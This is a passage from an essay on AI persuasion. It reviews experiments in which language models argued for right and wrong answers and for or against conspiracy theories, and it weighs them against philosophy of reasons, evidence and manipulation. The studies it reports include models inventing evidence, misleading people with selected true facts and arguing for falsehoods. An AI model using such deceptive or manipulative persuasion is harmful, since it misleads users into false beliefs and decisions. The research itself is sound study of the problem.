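Models don't obviously have this discomfort, but across the four experiments they conceded in 8% of the conversations where they were supposed to argue for a wrong answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where they argued for a right one. About half of the concessions came from a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half of its ten-day size on day 9, and models that were supposed to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time.

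A listener doesn't need to tell true claims from false ones if the persuader concedes. When Jones and colleagues removed the conversations with concessions from the combined data, the models' overall truth advantage fell just short of statistical significance, while the link between confidence and the truth advantage became, if anything, stronger. But removing these conversations may overcorrect, because some models conceded after the participant raised a good objection, and those participants were perhaps the best judges in the experiment.

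Jones and colleagues point out that when a model argued for the right answer, it was also arguing for the answer it would have given if asked directly. We therefore can't tell whether people were responding to the truth or to a model that argues better for what its training favours. The distinction makes little practical difference on most science questions. It would matter a great deal on a subject where the training data were wrong, or where a developer had deliberately biased the model, because the model might then argue better for the falsehood.

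### Learning that an adviser is wrong

Besides judging single arguments, people might protect themselves by learning which advisers to trust. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave each student an adviser with a particular record over the first four questions, then measured how persuasive the adviser was on the last.

In Experiment 1, students saw the right answer after every conversation. On the last question, an adviser that had been right all four times before persuaded 95% of them. One that had been right twice persuaded 80%, and one that had been wrong every time persuaded 61%. In Experiment 2, where nobody told the students the answers, each of the three advisers persuaded about nine students in ten. The 89% and 90% mentioned earlier are two of these results.

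The researchers ran those experiments at different times, so the groups of students might have differed. In Experiment 3, they therefore assigned feedback at random, and they found the same result. With feedback, the always-right adviser persuaded 67% of students to give up a correct answer on the last question, while the always-wrong adviser persuaded 21%.

People adjusted, but only partly. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer. The students in Experiment 1 had started with the other answer, so they only had to keep it. After four failures in a row, they rated this adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed its advice.

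Adjusting to a record is also a different ability from judging arguments. Students adjusted even to one-line hints, which contained no arguments to judge. They followed the hints 25% of the time when the source had always been right and 6% of the time when it had always been wrong. A bad record may even make people judge arguments less carefully. In Experiment 1, the truth advantage, measured as change in confidence, was 37 points larger after a mixed record than after a record of constant failure. Perhaps students who knew that the adviser was always wrong stopped considering whether it might be right this time, whereas those with a mixed adviser had to look at each case. But each of these groups had only about 40 students, and the difference in how many switched answers fell just short of significance.

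People trusted GPT-5 a lot from the start. In Experiment 4, it persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation where it disagreed with them. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which is not a reliable increase, and after a mixed record it persuaded only 55%. Feedback therefore seems to work mainly by reducing people's initial trust. Outside an experiment, people may never get that feedback. If the woman gives up her supplement and sleeps badly for a month, she still won't know whether the assistant was wrong, because bad sleep has many other possible causes.

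### Stronger models and other listeners

Most of these comparisons used older and probably weaker models than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues found more persuasive than experts. There are a few signs that the truth advantage might shrink as models improve. It was smaller for GPT-5 than for the human advisers, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the quiz, switching from a human persuader to Claude raised the odds of success by about 36% for right answers and 54% for wrong ones. DeepSeek reliably beat the human persuaders only when pushing wrong answers.

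The invented example in the last section assumed that a much stronger persuader would make specious arguments nearly as effective as sound ones. These results suggest this but don't establish it. GPT-5 also never conceded in its 702 conversations, which removed one source of protection. Jones and colleagues had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions, but GPT-4.5 had still conceded 4.6% of the time when it argued for wrong answers to the remaining questions. However, a better model can also make a better case for the truth, and none of the studies had two strong models argue opposing sides to the same listener.

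The listeners were also unusual. The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used psychology students at one American university, who were about 21 on average and were not paid for right answers. Experiment 4 recruited adults with an average age of 37, but all of them received feedback. We therefore don't know whether older adults without feedback would also fail to notice an unreliable adviser. Lack of payment probably isn't the main reason people accepted falsehoods, because Liu and colleagues paid their quiz takers for accuracy and Claude still misled many of them.

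All three research groups measured beliefs on the same day as the persuasion attempt. Costello and colleagues suggest that changes toward true beliefs might last longer, which seems plausible because people who accept a falsehood may later encounter evidence against it. Testing this would mean leaving people with false beliefs for weeks, which is hard to justify for beliefs about vaccines but easier for beliefs about Darwin's ship.

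We can also learn little about individuals from the conspiracy studies, since each participant heard only one side before the main measurement. The quiz is better for this because each person heard arguments for both right and wrong answers, but five of each are too few to measure precisely how well one person tells them apart.

Jones and colleagues looked for traits that made people harder to persuade. Students who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were not more resistant. But the analysis measured resistance to right and wrong advice together, so the students who enjoyed thinking may have been better at spotting bad arguments or just slower to accept any argument.

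## Being moved by reasons that only seem good

When people move as far toward conspiracy theories as away from them, it is tempting to conclude that they aren't responding to reasons at all. We can call this the argument from symmetry. It has two premises:

1. AI persuasion moves people about as far toward false claims as toward true ones.
2. People who were responsive to reasons would move further toward true claims.

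If both premises are true, the changes of mind that AI persuasion produces don't show that people are responsive to reasons. Costello and colleagues seem to agree when they call this kind of persuasion "truth-blind from the receiver's side". But they explain this by saying that people can't check claims in the middle of a conversation, so invented facts work about as well as real ones. People who can't check what they hear may still reason well about it.

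### How symmetrical is the evidence?

In a fourth study, Costello and colleagues assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, all of which had permission to invent evidence. Three of the models mostly argued for whichever side the researchers had assigned:

| Model | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
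|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | −17.1 points | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | −25.3 points | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | −18.5 points | 82% |

The simple average of the three is about 20 points in each direction. GPT-5.2, the fourth model, usually argued against the theory even when it was supposed to argue for it, and lowered belief by 14 points. If listeners were good at spotting false claims, models that made more of them should have been less persuasive. In the table, belief in the theory did rise less the more false claims a model made. But three models are too few to show a pattern, and Grok still raised belief by 20.9 points with claims that were mostly false. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories themselves false and 2% true.

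So the first premise fairly describes average beliefs, at least among people who start out unsure, but it does not hold for what people would say in public. Participants in the fourth study also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. After they heard the case against the theory, the proportion who would probably have posted in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably have posted against it rose by 22.2 points. After they heard the case for it, the proportion who would probably have posted in support rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

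Responsiveness to reasons covers action as well as belief, and people may want better evidence before they say something publicly. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing content that might be false. But the gap was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved toward the model's side, so at least part of it probably reflects concern for reputation, and someone can avoid sounding like a conspiracy theorist without having weighed any evidence.

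### Perfect forgeries

A listener can respond only to the evidence that reaches her, which is a problem for the second premise. The premise sounds obvious because true claims usually have better evidence behind them. But suppose two women read the same message, which describes an independent trial in which 400 people slept no better on the supplement than on dummy pills. The trial is real in the first woman's case, but in the second woman's case the assistant has invented it and the supplement actually works. If neither can look anything up, the second premise requires the first woman to change her view more, yet nothing in front of her could explain the difference.

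Epistemologists have debated a more extreme case since 1983, when Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised what is now called the new evil demon problem. In this case, someone has the same experiences, memories and habits of reasoning as you, but a demon produces her experiences, and her beliefs about the world around her are false. She knows nothing about that world, but most epistemologists who have written about the case think her beliefs are no less justified than yours.

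This is a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified only if a reliable process produced it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes several replies. Some philosophers deny that the victim's beliefs are justified and say that she merely has a good excuse. Kent Bach says that her beliefs aren't justified but that she is, because her errors don't come from a defect in her. Ernest Sosa and Juan Comesaña say that her beliefs come from an ability that would be reliable in a more hospitable environment.

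These replies differ on what to call her beliefs, but all of them are consistent with attributing her errors to her surroundings. The source of her errors is what matters for persuasion, because responsiveness to reasons is a property of the person.

However, being deceived through no fault of your own isn't enough to make you responsive to reasons. Robert Audi stresses that the beliefs of the demon's victim have more in their favor than those of a brainwashed person, even though neither set of beliefs was formed reliably. The difference is presumably that the victim would have believed something else if her experience had been different, while the brainwashed person would have believed the same thing whatever the evidence.

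The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a variation closer to AI persuasion. A woman lives normally until the day after her thirtieth birthday, when the demon starts deceiving her. She learned to form beliefs in a world where her methods worked, and she still has those methods when the deception begins. Likewise, the woman with the supplement probably learned what she knows about trials when people who described one in detail had usually read about it.

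But an assistant, unlike the demon, doesn't control everything its user could check. The woman isn't being unreasonable if she believes an invented trial is real, but she could search for it after the conversation. We learn little about her if she doesn't check during a ten-minute chat, but we would learn more if she cancelled a treatment she depended on without ever checking.

### Real, apparent and possessed reasons

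Arsenic in your lemonade is a real reason not to drink it, even if you don't know it's there. But you aren't irrational to drink it if nothing seems wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that being rational means responding to apparent reasons. An apparent reason is something that would be a good reason if it were as it seems to you, so even a fabricated statistic can be one.

Derek Parfit held a simple version of this view in *On What Matters* (2011). You have an apparent reason when you believe something that would give you a reason if it were true, and you ought rationally to respond to it. By this standard, a user who believes in an invented trial has an apparent reason to doubt the supplement, and she would be irrational to ignore it.

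Kurt Sylvan argues in *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be* (2015) that Parfit's definition of an apparent reason is too generous. Suppose Jones knows one fact that logically entails another, but only the greatest logicians could see the connection. Jones infers the second fact anyway, through a sloppy habit that happens to have worked so far. Under Parfit's definition, Jones has an apparent reason for his conclusion, though he seems to have reached it irrationally.

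On Sylvan's own account, something is an apparent reason for a person only if it seems to her to be the case, she feels drawn to treat it as a reason, and this attraction comes from a competence. The competence is a disposition to treat such things as reasons only when they would be reasons if true. If the good inference belongs to a wider pattern, the competence must also cover other cases of that pattern. Sylvan imagines a man, Weirdo, who learns that Bob is six feet tall and Mary five, and correctly concludes that Bob is taller. But when he learns that Sally is five feet tall and Billy four, he concludes that Sally is *not* taller, which shows that he doesn't understand why he was right about Bob.

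A competent person can still be wrong. In Sylvan's example, a trickster uses unusual lighting to fool a colour expert, who gets the colours wrong but hasn't lost her expertise. Similarly, a user who is persuaded by an invented trial can be fully rational if she understands trials in general and uses that understanding here. Another user, who accepts anything with a percentage in it, could read the same message and reach the same conclusion, but she wouldn't be responding to an apparent reason in Sylvan's sense.

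Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), instead connects rationality to the real reasons a person possesses. To possess a reason, a person must be in a position to know the fact that provides it, so nobody can possess a reason provided by the result of a trial that never took place. Defenders of such views can reply that the user has a different reason, such as the fact that a trial appears to have taken place. *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts* raises objections to this kind of reply. One worry is that the user may not have been thinking about appearances. If you asked her what changed her mind, she would talk about the 400 people in the trial.

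Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is only what she knows, so the user's evidence includes the fact that the assistant described a trial, but not the trial itself. She may therefore be more confident than her evidence warrants, though she has a good excuse. Nicholas Silins finds it odd that two people in situations they can't tell apart should have different degrees of confidence, and the two women who read the same message are in that position. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) suggests that radically different things can play the role of evidence, which might avoid this result. The trial could then justify one woman's belief, and the message alone could justify the other's.

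Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, has a good reason to want a strict standard of evidence. If evidence depended only on how things seem to a person, the beliefs of a sufficiently consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier might fit his evidence very well. Coherence is clearly not enough, and Fogal and Worsnip, in *Which Reasons?*, defend a deep distinction between being coherent and being reasonable. The denier may be coherent without being reasonable.

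But we can criticise the denier without saying that the woman with the invented trial lacked evidence. He has to ignore or explain away a great deal that a competent person would take seriously, while she took seriously the only trial she had heard about.

### Three ways to mislead the same woman

Whether a mistake comes from the listener or from what she hears depends on how the persuader misleads her.

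In the fabricated trial example, the woman infers from the trial that the supplement probably doesn't work. Her inference is a good one, since a real trial with the same result would support the same conclusion. The fault is in the evidence she was given, which was invented.

Now suppose the assistant invents nothing. It describes three real trials that found no effect and leaves out two that found one. This is paltering, which means misleading someone by a selection of true statements. To see how much difference it can make, suppose a trial has an 80% chance of finding an effect if the supplement works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each trial that finds nothing then favours "it doesn't work" by 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. Each trial that finds an effect favours "it works" by 8 to 1. If the trials are independent, then

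three trials without an effect: 4.5³ ≈ 91 to 1 against the supplement

all five trials: 91 ÷ 8² ≈ 1.4 to 1 against the supplement

Selecting the trials makes almost balanced evidence look like an overwhelming case. But the woman can know all three results she heard about, so they count as evidence on Williamson's view, and she can possess them as reasons on Lord's. Unlike the mistake in the invented trial case, hers can't be traced to a false input on either view. The fault still lies mainly in the information she received, because three trials chosen for their results aren't a fair sample of five. She would be partly at fault if she knew that the assistant was selecting trials and didn't discount what it told her.

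Models seem able to palter (mislead with true statements) effectively. In the first two studies by Costello and colleagues, the quarter of pro-theory conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points, not much less than the average for all pro-theory conversations. These conversations only happened to be the most accurate, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, and they may still have contained falsehoods. But the result suggests that a model can mislead people without making many false claims. Costello and colleagues distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion, and warn that fact-checkers can't flag a claim that is technically accurate.

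Selecting facts can also lead someone toward the truth. The assistant might leave out a badly run trial because it would probably mislead the woman. Some philosophers think even this can be wrongful manipulation. Her belief may end up more accurate, but the assistant has weighed some of the evidence for her.

In the last version, the assistant describes a real trial accurately and in full. Of 100 people who took the supplement, 60 still slept badly after a month, compared with 80 of 100 who took dummy pills. The assistant argues that the supplement is useless because most people who took it still slept badly, but these figures favour the supplement. If the woman accepts the argument, the assistant has encouraged her mistake, but the mistake is in her reasoning. She may not deserve blame, since many people have never learned to look at the comparison group.

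Most of the views about rationality don't count the woman as rational here. Even on Parfit's definition, the figures wouldn't be a reason to doubt the supplement, and on Sylvan's account she hasn't shown any competence. An older view would count her as rational, because it treats anything that seems to the person to be a reason as an apparent reason. We therefore can't use that view to tell someone who weighs reasons from someone who accepts whatever she hears.

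It can be hard to tell paltering from an appeal to a bias, because both use true statements. Moti Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor who doesn't intend to give a 90-year-old patient an expensive treatment that she wants. He tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, and she turns it down. She would have insisted on it if he had said that 90% survive. The two wordings give the same information, so her different responses to them must come from how she reasons. In the supplement case, leaving out two trials changes what the woman can know.

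The three versions of the supplement case also differ in what should make the woman reconsider:

| Version | What she hears | Her inference | What should make her reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated trial | False | Good | Learning that nobody ran the trial |
| Selected trials | True but incomplete | Good, unless she had reason to suspect a selection | Hearing about the other two trials |
| Fallacious argument | True and complete | Bad | Looking again at the figures she already has |

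Learning that nobody ran the trial is an undercutting defeater, meaning information that removes the support an argument gave to a claim without showing that the claim is false. A person who believed the claim because of the trial should then return to roughly her earlier view. In their fourth study, Costello and colleagues also corrected people who had heard the case *against* a theory, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. Those people may have dropped the false claims and kept the good arguments, as a responsive person would. But people who simply went along with a correction that still treated the theory as false could have shown the same result.

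### Manipulating people with good reasons

The fabricated trial works by giving the woman something to reason about, so it doesn't fit the common view of manipulation as getting around someone's reason or making it go wrong, though the fallacious argument does. Many familiar tactics work the same way as the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes exaggerating the advantages of an option among its examples, and a person can reason well about exaggerated advantages.

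Gorin goes further and argues that a person can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments. He rejects the view that manipulation must either bypass or subvert someone's rational capacities. Manipulation clearly doesn't have to bypass them. A politician who privately doubts that God exists may quote Scripture to win religious voters, and this works only because they can see his apparent faith as a reason to vote for him.

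One could reply that the politician subverts the voters' capacities by leading them away from what they really have reason to do. Claudia Mills defends a view of this kind, on which manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. She also observes that manipulators judge reasons by their effectiveness rather than their quality. Gorin points out that these two ideas conflict, because good reasons are sometimes the most effective.

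His main example is a man who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends the time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reasons for everything he convinced you of, and you believed it for those reasons. Still, if you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

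You responded to good reasons, whatever he intended. This is true whether his individual arguments were manipulative or only his hidden plan was. So if we discover that a company deployed an assistant to manipulate people, we still don't know whether the people it convinced were responsive to reasons.

A model instructed only to be as persuasive as possible is somewhat like Mills's manipulator, because it is meant to use whatever persuades. What persuades depends partly on the audience. If listeners reliably rejected bad arguments, the model would do better with good ones, or with bad ones that listeners couldn't tell from good ones.

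El-Sayed and colleagues would call such a forgery manipulation rather than "deceptive rational persuasion", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* doubts that it can be rational persuasion at all. The label "deceptive rational persuasion" would also not explain what manipulation is, if *An Elusive Concept* (2025) is right that no combination of rational persuasion, deception and coercion can.

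The phrase is coherent if "rational" describes how the listener responds, but contradictory if it means that the persuader provided real reasons, because an invented trial isn't a real reason. It is clearer to say that the persuader deceived the woman and that she responded rationally to an apparent reason.

### How much of the argument survives

The argument from symmetry doesn't show that people are unresponsive to reasons. If a persuader can make up equally convincing evidence for either side, people who weigh reasons will move about equally far in both directions, and so will people who yield to any skilled arguer. Observing the symmetry therefore gives little or no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

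But real fabrications are rarely that good. Listeners also have background knowledge, which should usually make a false conspiracy theory harder to argue for. If people weigh reasons, then, the truth should have at least a small advantage, and the lack of one is some evidence that they weren't weighing reasons. This evidence is weak, because the researchers chose people who were unsure about the theory and so probably knew little that would settle it. The truth did have a small advantage when the model had to argue accurately, which is roughly what we would expect if people had been reasoning from bad information before.

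The argument does succeed against anyone who takes these changes of mind as proof of responsiveness. A person who falls for a fabrication may lack receptivity to reasons, depending on why she couldn't tell that the evidence was bad. If the forgery would have fooled any careful reader, we can learn little about her receptivity from her mistake. But if she would also have believed a trial whose percentages added up to 140, she would have failed to recognise an obviously bad reason.

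A listener might also have the capacity to respond to reasons but be unable to use it at the time. Williamson imagines Connie, who normally avoids contradictions but comes to believe that 179 both is and isn't prime when a device scrambles her working memory. A model that makes 37 claims in 14 minutes could have a similar but milder effect. The listener would still be responsive to reasons in general, but this change of mind wouldn't come from her responsiveness.

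Researchers could separate these explanations by planting flaws in some of the invented evidence and varying how much time people have to find them. A receptive person should catch more of the obvious flaws than the subtle ones, and more of both when she has more time. If she still accepts obviously flawed evidence with plenty of time, neither the quality of the invented evidence nor the speed of the conversation can explain it.

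Even a receptive person may have to change her standards as fabrication becomes more common. The colour expert is still competent when the trickster first changes the lighting. But if she keeps trusting the colours she sees after several people have warned her about the lamps, she is partly responsible for her mistakes.

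## Whether people weigh the reasons or defer to the source

The woman with the supplement may have stopped taking it because she understood the point about bad weeks, or because an AI assistant told her to and she assumes that AI assistants know about sleep. Philosophers call it deference when someone believes something because the source says so, rather than because of the reasons the source gives.

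Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, use two examples to explain the difference between deferring to a source and weighing reasons. If a prominent physicist tells you that there are more than four phases of matter, you believe it because the physicist seems to know the subject. If a friend points out that the mountain bike you want would be slow and uncomfortable on your flat, paved ride to work, you can see for yourself that the point is good, so your friend needn't be an authority on bicycles. People can also do both, treating the source's opinion as one consideration among several.

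Some deference is almost unavoidable when the argument is about facts. If the assistant tells the woman that the manufacturer paid for the trials, she will probably take its word, but she can judge for herself whether the payment is a reason to doubt the results. So even someone who weighs arguments carefully usually defers about the premises. The question is whether she also defers about the conclusion, or would have reached a different one if the argument had been worse.

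### Comparing strong arguments with weak ones

The social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the standard way to test whether people weigh the reasons or defer to the source. They held that people sometimes think through the arguments in a message and sometimes rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. Strong arguments should persuade people more than weak ones if they are thinking the arguments through, but the quality of the arguments should make little difference if they are relying on cues.

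In a 1981 experiment with Rachel Goldman, Petty and Cacioppo had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory exam in their main subject. Some students believed the exam might start the next year, when they would have to take it, and others believed it might start in ten years. The arguments were either strong, with statistics and other data, or weak, with more quotations and personal opinion. The proposal supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a high school class. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who expected to take the exam, while the source mattered more to the others.

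A follow-up in 1984 varied the number of arguments as well as their quality. Students with little at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, whether the arguments were good or bad. For students with more at stake, extra arguments increased agreement only if they were good. So when models persuade people more by making 37 claims in a conversation, the increase could come from people evaluating the claims or from people being impressed by how many there are.

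The method can be extended to distinguish people who defer selectively from people who defer to anyone:

| How she changes her mind | Strong arguments instead of weak ones | A reliable source instead of an unreliable one |
|---|---|---|
| She weighs the arguments | Moves further | Moves further where she must take facts on trust |
| She defers to sources she has reason to trust | Little difference | Moves further |
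| She defers to any confident source | Little difference | Little difference |

Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by checking which ones prompted favourable thoughts in similar students, so "strong" meant convincing to people like the participants. Among people who overrate testimonials, testimonials would count as strong arguments. If strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones do, that shows people attended to the content, but to learn about receptivity, researchers need arguments that are good or bad by some independent standard.

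Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues came closer to this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025). Participants judged news headlines with help from an AI system that classified each headline as true or false and sometimes also explained why. Deceptive explanations misled people more than a wrong classification alone, and they changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did. But logically invalid explanations deceived people less.

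These participants seem to have paid some attention to whether the conclusion followed from the explanation, since someone who deferred to the system would have accepted its verdict whether or not the explanation made sense. But checking that a conclusion follows doesn't protect people against a valid argument from an invented fact, which may be why deceptive explanations were so effective overall.

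### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI persuades through reasons comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists had thought that people hold conspiracy theories because the theories meet needs such as certainty or control, and that evidence would therefore hardly affect them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. A believer often knows a lot about the theory and has particular evidence in mind, which a standard correction doesn't address.

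Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. They gave each description to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. The participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds of conversation, which took 8.4 minutes on average, belief had fallen by about 20%. In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed something neutral, and in the second it fell 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation.

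These figures come from the original article, which *Science* later flagged. Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that an error in merging code had put extra rows in the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers posted a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that persisted two months later.

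The researchers had told *Science* that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The correction therefore changes the sample and the details of the analysis, but gives little reason to doubt that the conversations reduced belief.

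It is less clear why people changed their minds. The persistence of the changes is some evidence that they weighed the reasons, because Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that changes of mind last longer when people have thought about the arguments. But people may also keep a belief they took on trust if nobody challenges it.

People who trusted generative AI or institutions more changed their minds further, which may be a sign of deference. But the conversations also worked on people with minimal trust in AI, for whom a statistical model estimated reductions of between 6.7 and 13.6 points. If the effect came entirely from trust in the source, we would expect almost no effect on these people.

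A careful listener would also be moved less by a source she distrusts, since she has to take its factual claims partly on trust. If the assistant tells her that steel loses half its strength well below its melting point, she has a strong reason to give up one popular argument about the collapse of the World Trade Center, but only if she believes the claim about steel. So we would expect larger effects among trusting people whether they defer about the conclusion or only about the premises.

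The conversations also lowered belief in 15 common conspiracy theories by an average of about 3 points, even though each conversation was about only one theory. Learning why one theory fails may teach people to look for the same mistakes in others. But evidence about who shot President Kennedy has almost no bearing on whether a company is hiding a cure for cancer, so people might also have reported less belief in the other theories to appear less conspiratorial in general.

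### Taking away the evidence

The same three researchers looked for the cause more directly in *Just the facts* (2025), which tested eight versions of the procedure with 1,297 people. The effect survived changes such as making the model more concise. Only one version undermined it. In that version, the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence, and it had no detectable effect.

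This is strong evidence against the idea that conspiracy believers simply adopt the AI's opinion. They could tell that it disagreed with them, and its disagreement alone didn't change their minds. An analysis of the model's strategies supports the same conclusion, because only reasoning-based tactics significantly accounted for the change in belief. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. The effect was also larger among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to consider evidence against one's own views.

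However, each version averaged only about 160 participants, so a small effect of disagreement alone could have gone undetected. People's explanations of what persuaded them may also be wrong, since "the evidence convinced me" is more flattering than "I assumed the computer was right".

A more serious problem is that leaving out the evidence may also make the source look worse. If an assistant keeps insisting that a theory is false without giving any facts, a listener may suspect that the assistant has none. Someone who defers to sources that seem competent would then stop deferring. The experiment shows that counterevidence is necessary, but people might weigh it as an argument or take it as a sign that the assistant knows what it is talking about.

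Researchers could separate these by having the model present counterevidence that sounds impressive but has no bearing on the theory. A person who weighs arguments should be moved less by an accurate list of facts about steel production than by a fact about how steel behaves in a fire. If both worked equally well, the facts would be serving mainly as a cue.

Another experiment suggests that some people learned more than a conclusion. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a study of 789 Americans conducted in the days after an assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Those who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt had a five-turn conversation with a model, and their belief fell compared with a control group, whose members either chatted about an unrelated topic or read a fact sheet about the attempt.

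Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump's life, the people who had talked to the model were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The model couldn't have told them what to think about something that hadn't happened yet, so they apparently applied something from the first conversation to a new case. That may have been an understanding of why such theories are often weak, or a blanket suspicion of conspiracy theories. To tell which, we would need to know how they responded to a real conspiracy.

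### Changing who seems to be speaking

If people defer to the source, changing the apparent source should change how much they are persuaded, even when the words stay the same. Boissin and colleagues tested this in a study of conspiracy theories and other dubious beliefs with 955 participants. GPT-4o argued against the belief in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a more human style. Neither change made a significant difference to how much participants changed their minds.

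The deception seems to have worked on many people. In the group that expected an expert, 45% later wrote descriptions showing they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Participants with an AI partner used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they used words that connect arguments, so people apparently argued in much the same way with either partner.

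Boissin and colleagues conclude that these conversations persuade people because of the facts and evidence in them. This goes somewhat further than their result supports, because both labels name sources that many people consider credible. A person who defers to both AI systems and experts would have changed her mind equally under either label. A better test would attribute the same messages to a source that participants have reason to distrust, such as a program with a record of inventing quotations.

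Ballot and colleagues found that the label did matter in discussions of COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Participants' confidence fell by 13.8 points relative to the control group when they thought they were debating a human, and by 7.9 points when they knew they were debating an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the messages in both cases from the same instructions.

The supposed humans weren't experts on COVID-19. The researchers introduced them as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and it made no difference which. So people probably weren't deferring to greater expertise. They did rate the human partner as more neutral, and this difference in ratings accounted statistically for 3.9 of the 5.9 points between the labels. (They gave those ratings after the conversation, so people who had been persuaded may simply have thought better of the person who persuaded them.)

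Giving more weight to a neutral partner can be part of weighing the evidence, since facts that someone has selected to support one side prove less. Similarly, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may consider the source as an additional way to judge a subject that matters to them accurately, and not just as a shortcut.

Their result may also overstate the effect of the label. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of the original human-label group. Those who remained may have been more trusting than the people in the AI group, where there was no deception to detect. The groups were similar in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers hadn't measured gullibility.

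Even if the figures are accurate, the same messages still reduced belief by nearly 8 points when people knew they came from an AI, which they rated as less neutral. The label seems to have changed how much weight people gave the arguments, but it can't explain the whole effect.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

The strongest evidence for deference comes from moral questions. Landes and colleagues gave participants everyday dilemmas in which self-interest conflicts with consideration for others. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the self-interested option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

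In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human with a PhD in philosophy. People who read self-interested advice gave answers about 13 points more self-interested than people who read altruistic advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice was about equally persuasive whichever source it was attributed to.

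The second study gave some participants direct experience of a bad adviser. All 490 participants first answered a dilemma, then asked a system called AdviceAI their own questions. The system was useful in one condition, while in the other it gave advice such as dealing with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. All participants then saw sensible advice about the original dilemma, which they believed AdviceAI had just written, and answered the dilemma again.

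People noticed the difference in quality, rating the useful system at 38 and the absurd one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50. But the absurd system's final advice was no less persuasive. Altruistic and self-interested advice moved people's answers 24 points apart when it came from the useful system and 29 points apart when it came from the absurd one. The difference between these effects could easily be chance, but given the standard error, a bad record could have reduced the effect by about 5 points at most.

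This rules out deference based on trust the adviser had earned. People might instead have recognised good reasons in the advice, or deferred because this particular piece of advice sounded competent.

To decide between these, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons in a third study with 663 people. All participants first used the helpful version of AdviceAI, and all the final advice favoured the self-interested option. The system defended its recommendation in one of three ways:

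- With good reasons, such as that the extra $100 could pay for education or future technology.
- With no reasons beyond the recommendation itself, which the researchers padded to a similar length by neutrally restating the dilemma.
- With absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Across those two groups, the average answer became less altruistic, falling from 25.3 to 16.9. People given no reasons moved 6.9 points toward self-interest, while people given absurd reasons moved 6.9 points toward the altruistic option.

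Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless they notice something wrong with it. In their account, people skim the advice to check that it "seems good enough", as they might skim code written by a model before running it. They cite a 2026 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which similarly found that ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma was about as persuasive without a justification as with one.

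### Did people supply their own reasons?

There are three problems with inferring deference from the third study, apart from the usual caution about a single experiment.

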